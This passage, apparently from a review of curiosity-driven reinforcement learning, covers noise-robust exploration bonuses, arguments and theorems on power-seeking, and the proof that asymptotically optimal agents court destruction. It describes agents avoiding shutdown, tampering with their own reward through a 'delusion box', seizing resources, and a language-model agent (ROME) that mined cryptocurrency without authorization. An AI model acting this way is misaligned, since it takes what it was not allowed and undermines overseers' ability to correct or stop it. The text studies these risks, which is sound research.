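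Random network distillation copes with random events as long as the inputs repeat, but every new random picture is a new input. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with random photographs. This noise distracted both agents using distillation and agents using Pathak's features. They suggest that distillation fails when the source of noise can produce many new states.

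Noise that the agent can trigger also changes how the agent ranks its actions. Static that appears on a quarter of all frames whatever the agent does raises the expected bonus of every action equally, while static produced by only one action raises the expected bonus of that action alone. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, tested both cases in a small maze, using a prediction-error method called BYOL-Explore. Even static at random times hurt exploration badly, because it was so much larger than any other change on the screen. When the agent could trigger static by standing still, it stood still endlessly.

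### Subtracting the noise

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is aleatoric and subtract it. The agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues built predict the next observation $s$ and also the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the noise in it. Averaged over the $D$ numbers that make up an observation, the bonus is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_j-\hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big]$$

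For the fair coin, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero if $\eta = 1$. In a set of small grid worlds, a noise button barely affected the agents with this bonus but greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited. The agents with this bonus also did best in the two video games with the noise button, although distillation and Pathak's features were better without it.

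In those two games the researchers set $\eta$ to 2, which gives the fair coin a bonus of −0.25. An agent with this setting would avoid a harmless coin toss, but the formula would not penalize it for stepping off a cliff where the fall is certain. An observer might therefore mistake its avoidance of randomness for caution.

The method's weak point is its variance estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, and an exploring agent seeks out such observations.

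### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. They compare the problem to betting on a hidden die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact and the rules, the loss was certain. A player who did not know the rules could not have made this inference and could still learn from another bet.

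Their agent therefore earns a bonus for what it cannot explain even in hindsight. One network summarizes whatever was unpredictable about each outcome, and another reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this summary. The reconstruction error is part of the bonus. If the summary copied the outcome, the error would always be zero, so a further term penalizes any information in the summary that the agent could have predicted from the state and action.

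In the small maze, this agent explored as well with static on demand as without it. Jarrett and colleagues also tried *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move instead of the new one. Without the game's score, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight explored most of the rooms. These results come from three runs each. The version with hindsight also scored much higher than BYOL-Explore in *Bank Heist*, but this is weaker evidence of exploration, since the trapped agent of Mavor-Parker and colleagues scored well there too.

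### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 solution was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their errors. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version for neural networks called Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent updates its model of the environment at regular intervals. Let $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ be the logarithm of the model's mean squared error after update $\tau$. A second network, $g$, learns to predict how large this logarithm would have been before the update. The bonus is the difference:

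$$r_i = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon^{(\tau)}(o_{t+1})$$

where $o_t$ is the present observation, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ what the agent sees next. For the fair coin, the squared error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. An update that halves the squared error on something learnable earns $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Hou and colleagues show that comparing the agent's current model with a single saved earlier model can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. The network $g$ avoids this problem by estimating an average error. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero and that information gain sets a lower limit on the bonus.

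The first test of Learning Progress Monitoring used images of handwritten digits, some followed by a predictable image and others by a random one. The bonus for both kinds reached zero after about 150 training steps. The subtraction method needed about 400, and until then it gave the two kinds different bonuses, which would have drawn an agent towards the noise for a while. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring reached an average of 1,348 across one version without noise and two with it, 95 more than the next best method. In the version without noise, another method did slightly better.

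Another test used the underpowered car in a valley. Hou and colleagues added a control that froze the car and replaced the agent's readings with random numbers, and they measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited:

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
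| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least when the noise was available, but it explored less than some other methods when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between its five runs. The results for prediction error with Pathak's features are much clearer, since adding one control took it from one of the best explorers to the worst.

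### Disagreement and Conditional Information Gain

Disagreement, the runner-up in the noisy version, needs several models that learn from the same experience. The models' predictions differ where the agent has seen little, and the bonus is the size of that difference. On a fair coin, all the models learn to predict 0.5. They are still off by 0.5 on every toss, but the bonus disappears because their predictions no longer differ.

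Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, improved on this for agents that plan by imagining a short sequence of future steps. Plain disagreement pays in full for every step of a plan, even if they all investigate the same uncertain doorway. Their reward, Conditional Information Gain, discounts the repetition:

$$r_t = \log\big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^{\top}\tilde{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}\big)$$

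$K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step $t$, and $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of the noise across the $d$ dimensions of the state. The last term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 4 and the noise term is 1. The bonus for the first step is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If the second step would resolve the same uncertainty, the last term is $4 \times 4/5 = 3.2$, and the bonus for that step is only $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.59$. If it would resolve an unrelated uncertainty, the last term is zero and the bonus is the same as for the first step.

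Joseph and colleagues compared seven methods on twelve tasks, five of which included noise that the agent could trigger. On the three noisy grid-world tasks, five of the seven methods, including random network distillation, fell to almost no successes. Only Conditional Information Gain and plain disagreement kept succeeding, and Conditional Information Gain did better on all three. It also kept nearly all of its coverage when the researchers added noise to a maze for a simulated four-legged robot.

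It was not the best method on every task. One rival had about twice as many successes on a quiet grid-world task, and another did best on a noisy puzzle, for reasons that Joseph and colleagues say they cannot explain. They describe disagreement as immune to noise by construction, but plain disagreement still covered less of the robot maze when there was noise. Jarrett and colleagues add that, in practice, the models' predictions often start to agree too early in such methods, so the bonus vanishes while the agent still has something to learn.

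### Time lost to things that do not matter

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much time an agent can spend distracted by noise. They compared an agent using random network distillation with a goal-conditioned agent, which heads for states that resemble a given goal in its learned representation. The places this second agent visits without finding the goal come to resemble the goal less. Both agents had to cross a maze of four rooms, one of which had an extra coordinate that changed at random on every step.

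The distillation agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of the possible states, most of which existed only because of the noise, while the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. Their success rates fell by similar amounts, about 11% and 8% respectively. In this small maze, the noise mainly wasted the agent's time and seldom made it fail.

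In another version, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the random coordinate with one the agent fully controlled but did not need for the task. The distillation agent visited 65% of the states and the goal-conditioned agent 40%. A noise filter would not have helped, because the agent could learn everything about the extra coordinate.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

An agent that maximizes the sum of task reward and novelty bonus can neglect the task whenever novelty is easier to get. People do something similar. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that people searching for money explored too much, even when exploring did not help them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, using a small world with a goal at the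 top and a corridor at the bottom. The agent received 1 point for every step at the goal. The corridor contained dots that moved to new places in every episode, so they stayed novel. An agent with a distillation bonus did worse than one with no bonus because the corridor distracted it.

Reducing the weight of the bonus helps here but harms exploration in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*. Chen and colleagues instead require the policy to remain optimal for the task:

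$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

$J_E$ is the expected return from the task reward alone, and $J_{E+I}$ is the expected return from both rewards. Under the constraint, the agent can use novelty to choose among policies that are equally good for the task, but it cannot give up any task reward for novelty.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so the algorithm trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the main policy with it. The main policy maximizes $(1+\alpha)r_e + r_i$. The algorithm raises $\alpha$ when the main policy collects less task reward than the second policy and lowers $\alpha$ when it collects more. Suppose the corridor gives 2 points of novelty per step and the goal gives 1 point of task reward. The agent then prefers the corridor until $\alpha$ rises above 1. In the experiment,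 $\alpha$ fell at first, which encouraged exploration, and rose once the agent had found the goal.

Chen and colleagues then tested the method on 61 Atari games. An agent with an ordinary distillation bonus had a 49% chance of beating an agent with no bonus, so the bonus made no difference on average. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65%. The constrained agent also did about as well as the ordinary one on the games where the bonus helps, so it did not gain on easy games by doing worse on hard ones. Its advantage was less consistent when the researchers replaced distillation with Pathak's prediction-error bonus.

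Another solution is to rewrite the bonus so that it cannot affect which policy is best. In its basic form, this method assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains when it enters a state with high potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a run of $T$ steps, everything cancels except $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the final potential is zero, every policy receives the same total from a given starting state, so the best policy for the task stays the best.

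A novelty bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its present state, so it does not fit this basic form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to such bonuses and shows how to convert any of them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes this kind of work as an advance on the usual practice of testing bonuses only by experiment. The guarantee applies to the policies that are optimal once learning is over, and does not limit what the agent tries while learning.

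### Learnable dangers

Noise filters remove the bonus for things the agent cannot learn to predict, but many dangers are easy to learn. For example, an industrial press may close whenever someone pulls a lever. An agent using Learning Progress Monitoring earns 0.69 for halving its squared error in predicting the press, the same as it would for a lamp. The bonus fades only when the agent can predict the press well, and by then it may have closed the press many times, whether or not anyone's hand was inside.

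Once the agent has learned the odds, the filters remove its attraction to a machine that injures one user in a thousand at random, but the agent still has no reason to avoid the machine.

The constraint used by Chen and colleagues helps only as far as the task reward accounts for harm. A delivery robot that loses no points for knocking people down can do so and still satisfy the constraint exactly. Preventing this would require a penalty for harm in the task reward or a cost budget, which limits expected harm separately from reward.

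## Whether an agent that wants to learn will gather resources and control

To learn how an industrial press behaves, an agent needs the press, electricity to run it and the chance to pull the lever many times. Most learning requires resources like these. An agent whose reward depends on learning therefore has a reason to obtain equipment, energy, access and time, and perhaps to take them from people. Some mathematics supports this argument, but there is very little observational evidence for it.

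### From learning to resources

The argument has five steps:

1. The agent's reward rises with how much it learns.
2. More equipment, energy, computing power and access would let it learn more, or learn faster.
3. It learns nothing further once somebody switches it off or locks it out.
4. It plans far enough ahead to take these facts into account.
5. Its reward does not distinguish its own resources from anybody else's.

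If all five conditions hold, the agent does best by gathering resources and preventing people from stopping it. It will take what belongs to others whenever that is the most efficient way to learn.

Omohundro (2008) made a more general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that AI systems will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers counteract them. They can lead to a wish to learn, since a system without a good model of itself would want to build one through study. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless-looking goal gives it a motive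 to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want these resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

A curious agent may need more than a chess robot does, because some facts can be learned only by experimenting on other people's property or on the people themselves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system has given every living person several tumours, because using them all as experimental subjects is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs.

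### Agents built to seek knowledge

The agents driven most purely by curiosity are theoretical. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed one with no task or teacher, whose only goal is to explore its whole world in the best possible way. It is related to AIXI, an agent that considers every world a computer program could describe and gives simpler worlds more weight. No real computer could run either agent exactly.

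Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, measure such an agent's knowledge by the possible worlds it has ruled out:

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, and $\rho(h)$ is the total probability the agent originally gave to the worlds that still fit that history. If eight worlds were equally likely at the start and only two still fit, $u$ has risen from −1 to −0.25. The agent tries to maximize $u$ at a single moment, a fixed number of steps ahead, so it loses nothing by spending the early steps on preparation, as long as it knows more by then.

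This formula works only in worlds without chance. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his original agent had the noisy-television problem. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with an agent that maximizes expected information gain. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the formula as

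$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

Each $\nu$ is a possible world, $w_\nu$ is the agent's current belief in it, and $\xi$ is the agent's prediction, an average of the worlds' predictions. Suppose a sealed box contains a red ball in one world and a blue ball in another, and the agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely. Opening the box is worth $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. Tossing a coin that is fair in both worlds is worth nothing, because each world's prediction is the same as the average.

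Orseau and his co-authors show that this agent does not count noise as information and avoids inescapable traps. In a trap where the agent always observes the same thing whatever it does, it has nothing left to learn. Like the caution of the curious agent beside the ledge when a fall is permanent, this agent's caution protects only its own supply of information. *AIXIjs* (2017) counts knowledge-seeking agents' independence from an arbitrary reward signal as an advantage, but this independence also means that their objective has no place for a penalty for harm.

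Ring and Orseau asked how different agents would behave if they could use a "delusion box" to tamper with their own inputs. An agent that maximizes reward sets the box to show it the highest possible reward forever. If its average reward would otherwise be 0.5 out of 1, it does this once it is more than two-thirds sure that such a box exists, if not sooner. The best knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box, because it can learn nothing from a signal it has written itself.

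They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which in effect lets it kill the agent. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since survival is all it needs to keep receiving its fake reward. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, and the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but it must also keep interacting with the outside world.

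Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it does what it was designed to do. That gives no assurance about how it would treat people who stood between it and something new. Their model also cannot show whether the agent would try to get more computing power. In the model, an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the agent's code, but a real agent would have to get its computing power from somewhere.

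Most existing curious agents are reinforcement learners that maximize a number, so they are closer to the agent that uses the delusion box. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can interfere with its own reward. A sufficiently capable agent with a novelty bonus could therefore want control either to learn more or to set the bonus to its maximum without learning anything. The second reason applies to any other reward too.

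### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted return available from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change its current state, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 0.5 on average. If it can choose between two states to stay in, it takes the better one and averages 2/3. With three, the average is 3/4.

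The main result rests on swapping rewards. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to one dead end, or right to a junction that leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of the left dead end with that of the best one on the right produces a function that makes right the better choice. Each reward function that favors left therefore has a counterpart that favors right, and the extra dead end on the right means that additional functions favor right. If each of the three dead ends is equally likely to be the best, going right is optimal two times in three.

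An agent that has been shut down also can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown if it could end up in several other states instead. The same is true of dying in *Pac-Man*, even though most of those reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state, and a policy that is already optimal. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, although designers do not pick reward functions at random. Actions that lead to more power are not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that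 far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from other agents.

A novelty bonus violates a further assumption, that each state has a fixed reward. A designer could restore the assumption by including visit counts in the state, but counts only rise, so no state would occur twice. The results about shutdown concern states that an agent can stay in or keep returning to, so they do not directly apply to an agent that pursues novelty.

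An agent with a count bonus collects a larger total bonus when it can spread its visits over many states, so locking it in one room would reduce its reward. This argument is more direct than one that averages over possible goals.

Exploration can also increase an agent's power without the agent taking anything. Turner and colleagues extend their definition of power to agents that do not yet know how their environment works. In a small world with five possible endings and random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can only act at random has a power of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three of the endings, its power is 3/4, and with all five it is 5/6. A curious agent would gain this ability as a by-product of learning, even if it had no interest in control.

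### Useful resources and pursued resources

Thorstad objects that such arguments jump from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad also argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem by Turner and colleagues establishes that an agent that pursues some power will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently.

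The bank example depends on values that compete with money. An agent with a novelty bonus and no other reward has no competing values, so the objection hardly applies to it. The objection applies to an agent that also has a task reward only if that reward penalizes the harm in question heavily enough.

Thorstad expects advanced systems to have competing values because language models already show a good understanding of morality. When Thorstad put Russell's cancer problem to GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models, it refused to infect anybody and said it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model will behave, especially after further training on a different reward. But it does suggest that a language model begins that training with a lot of information about what people value, unlike a network that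 learns to play a game from novelty alone, which begins with none.

The objection about degree applies to purely curious agents too. An agent that could learn more with a second camera has a reason to get one. It would have a reason to seize a power station only if it expected to get much more information from it than from anything easier to obtain.

### When gathering resources pays

A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose an agent learns 1 bit per step with its present equipment. It could instead spend $k$ steps, learning nothing, on getting an instrument that would let it learn 2 bits per step from then on. With discount factor $\gamma$, getting the instrument is the better choice when

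$$2\gamma^k > 1$$

The discount factor also determines how many steps an agent will spend on equipment. At 0.9, the agent will spend up to 6 steps on the instrument, and at 0.99 it will spend up to 68. An agent that maximizes only its next bonus will not spend any.

The calculation assumes that there is always more to learn. If only 50 bits remain, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will spend no more than 11 steps on the instrument, because it would soon have nothing left to learn with it. Information gain runs out whenever the agent starts with a limited number of possible worlds. An agent that considers 1,024 worlds equally likely can gain at most 10 bits on average, however much equipment it has.

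Caron and colleagues recommend intrinsic rewards that fade to zero once the agent understands how its local environment works. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes another design, BayesExp, which pursues task reward most of the time and seeks information only when the expected gain exceeds a threshold. Both designs reduce the time an agent has a use for extra resources, although the BayesExp threshold falls towards zero, so smaller and smaller gains can make the agent explore again.

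A fading bonus can also have the opposite effect if novelty runs out nearby but not elsewhere. Suppose the agent has explored nearly all of its surroundings and learns only 0.1 bits per step, while a new instrument would yield 1 bit per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will spend up to 229 steps getting the instrument. It may therefore leave hard-to-obtain or forbidden sources of information until last, as the curious agent did with the dangerous ledge.

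An agent has less incentive to gather resources when novelty is easy to find. If a screen in the room already provides 2 bits per step, the agent has no reason to spend even one step on an instrument that provides the same. Distraction makes a curious agent less useful, but it may also keep the agent from seeking more resources. A bonus that filters out noise removes some of these distractions, so a better filter could strengthen the agent's incentive to gather resources.

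The agent must also know that resources would help. An agent that learns only from its own rewards will not save up for a microscope it has never used, just as the Mario agent never practised the jump over the pit. An agent that can plan with a good model of the world, or that has read about microscopes, could save up for one.

An agent is therefore most likely to gather resources if it is far-sighted and well-informed, has a lot left to learn, can't easily learn it nearby, and loses nothing by taking what it needs. On the small grid, adding empowerment to the reward helped keep the agent out of the lava, but it would also give the agent a direct reason to seek control.

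### Novelty bonuses in language models

Several research groups have trained language models with explicit novelty bonuses. This shows that such training is possible, but not how AI companies train their main products.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to make output more varied. It uses prediction error to measure how novel the text written so far is, and adds this to a task reward that is mostly close to zero until the answer ends. Other methods try to improve reasoning by encouraging a model to approach a problem in different ways. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains why researchers cannot simply copy the bonuses that worked in games. Counting is unsuited to the enormous number of things a model could write, and prediction error and random network distillation need additional networks, which add complexity at this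 scale.

Much of this research is about limiting the bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) keeps its count-based bonus only for stretches of text where it is consistently high and discards isolated spikes, because a bonus on everything would encourage aimless exploration. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds the bonus only after comparing how well the answers did on the task, so that novelty cannot distort the comparison. The cap in *CDE* means that an answer with a task reward of zero earns no bonus, however surprising it is.

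These safeguards protect only performance on the task. But the bonuses give a model little reason to gather resources, because it can earn a bonus by writing something unusual, which takes no equipment and ends with the answer. The same bonus could be more dangerous in an agent that runs software tools for hours, because its text would include commands, and an unusual command can do damage.

The claim that curiosity leads agents to gather resources rests almost entirely on theory. In games, curious agents have learned to stay alive and to kill enemies that blocked their way, which fits the argument's claims about survival and access. Those experiments did not test whether a curious agent would stockpile equipment, take it from its owner or resist a person trying to switch the agent off.

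*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a language-model agent called ROME, describes the agent using computing resources during training without being prompted or authorized to, including to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks did not require this. The agent earned reward only for passing all of a task's tests, so the behaviour came from trial and error on tasks rather than a novelty bonus.

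## The proof that unlimited exploration ends in destruction or incapacity

An agent can explore too much even without a novelty bonus if its designers require it to eventually do as well as possible in whatever world it inhabits. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the world, an agent that meets this requirement will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

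### Two standards of eventual success

The agent in the theorem has a single run with no resets, and its reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The world can be any that a computer program could simulate, including one with chance events, so it may never return to an earlier state. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that receiving the highest reward forever is worth 1.

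Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that happened before step $t$. In a possible world $\nu$, the agent's policy $\pi$ has value $V^\pi_\nu$ and the best policy has value $V^*_\nu$. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0$$

with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average shortfall to vanish:

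$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\big] = 0$$

An agent that makes a serious but reversible mistake at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on fails the strong standard, but it can meet the weak one because the mistakes become too rare to affect the average.

Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap passes. Most theorists set a stricter standard, which requires an agent to do nearly as well as if it had followed the best policy from the start. Agents designed to meet that standard in ergodic worlds were already well known to fall into traps in non-ergodic ones. Cohen and colleagues showed that even the more lenient standards are enough to lead an agent to destruction or incapacity.

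### No Heaven

The proof assumes that the true world, $\mu$, offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1$$

The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that receives rewards of 1 and 0 on alternate steps never has a value above about 0.53.

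The assumption would fail if an agent could take control of its own reward signal and permanently set it to the maximum, as the reward-maximizing agent does with a delusion box. An agent that knew it had reached such a heaven could safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote keep trying everything regardless, so the conclusion holds for those agents without the assumption.

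### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a robot regularly passes a lever. It has pulled the lever three times to no effect, and it never pulls it again. Imagine a second world identical to the true one until the fourth pull, after which every reward is 1 forever. If a program can simulate the true world, a slightly longer program can simulate the second, since it only has to count the pulls as well.

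Everything the robot has experienced fits both worlds, and because it never makes the fourth pull, its future is the same in both too. In the true world its value stays below 1, say at 0.8 or less, so the same holds in the second world. But the best policy in the second world is worth 1 whenever the robot stands at the lever. The robot therefore falls short by at least 0.2 every time it passes the lever, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The same argument works however many pulls the robot makes before stopping, so to meet the standard it must keep pulling the lever forever.

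Cohen and colleagues build the argument up from single steps to routines of any length. If an agent performs the first nine steps of a ten-step routine infinitely often but completes the tenth only finitely often, then in some world of this kind it keeps stopping one step short of heaven. A program must be able to carry out the routine and recognize the situation in which it starts, and that situation must keep recurring. For weakly optimal agents, it must recur in a positive share of all steps.

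One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't be sure and might be missing out on flying all the time. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and would have to do so again if it survived.

An agent can explore infinitely often and still explore rarely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built an agent called Inq that never stops exploring, although its chance of exploring approaches zero. They illustrate this with an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. On average, it explores about 14 times in its first million steps and 28 times in its first trillion, and the total grows without limit. If the probability were $1/t^2$, the agent would explore fewer than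 two times on average, even if it ran forever.

### From trying everything to destruction

Suppose that one routine destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The chance that the agent survives $k$ tries is then at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent's chance of surviving is about 50% after 69 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent will keep trying the routine as long as it survives, so its chance of surviving forever is zero. This is true even if the agent knows before each try that it has a 99% chance of surviving it.

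This argument applies to any event the agent could cause. Cohen and colleagues prove that every such event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops encountering recognizable situations in which some routine would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. For instance, a robot with burnt-out motors can no longer drive off a cliff. They would not describe a chess program as incapacitated merely because it cannot destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that had lost every means of self-destruction would have lost most other abilities too, since even a pen gives a person the means.

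The word "incapacitated" can be an overstatement, though. If engineers fence off the only cliff, falling becomes inaccessible, but the robot has lost nothing it needed. The authors accept that, under some definitions, destruction could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. Their interpretation is most convincing in an open world, where any agent that can move and handle objects can find another way to destroy itself.

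The theorem applies to every event, including the death of a bystander. The agent therefore either eventually kills someone or loses the ability to do so, perhaps by destroying itself.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable world, maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable and illustrate it with a simpler agent of the same type.

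This agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward of 1 and 1/4 to it doing so from the start. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent always takes the first action, its value is 0.5. If it instead tries the second action once at the start, and keeps it only if it pays, its value is

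$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

so it should explore. Now suppose that it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which payment has already begun, and leaves the agent 102/103 sure, or about 99%, that payment will never come. Another try is then worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent is right to stop. If the second action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

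The agent stops because it no longer expects exploring to increase its reward, not because it is cautious. If the first try of the second action also had a probability $p$ of leaving the agent with no reward ever again, its value would be $(1-p) \times 0.5875$, so the agent would still try it at any risk below about 15%.

### What the theorem does and does not imply

The theorem concerns the limit and doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. If an agent tried a routine with a 1% risk of death with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it would have an even chance of surviving about $7 \times 10^{29}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than 20 trillion years. An asymptotically optimal agent could therefore, in principle, outlast any use that people had for it.

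Other schedules are much less forgiving. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts its own future rewards without modelling the world, and takes a random action on a fixed fraction $\tau$ of steps. They prove a relaxed form of strong optimality, in which the shortfall eventually stays at or below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, for exploration rates up to

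$$\tau = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent takes one random action in 10,000 steps. If one of its four actions were always fatal, it would pick that action at random about once in 40,000 steps. At a billion steps a second, it would die almost immediately.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. The robot has to keep pulling the lever because, as far as it knows, the next pull might lead to heaven. If its designers can build in the knowledge that levers do not lead to heaven, it can stop. The curious game-players have no guarantee of doing well in every computable world, so the theorem does not imply that they will be destroyed.

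Cohen and colleagues chose such general worlds because they want to understand advanced agents acting in the real world. If they had proved the result only for small worlds that the agent can fully observe, readers might expect the problem to fade as AI improves, just as they expect self-driving cars to crash less. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that an agent might acquire the knowledge it lacks as children do. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to recognize which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

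Designers can also drop the demand for optimality, as Cohen recommends. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about the paper, his advice on safe exploration is "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and he suggests leaving it to a person or another trusted entity.

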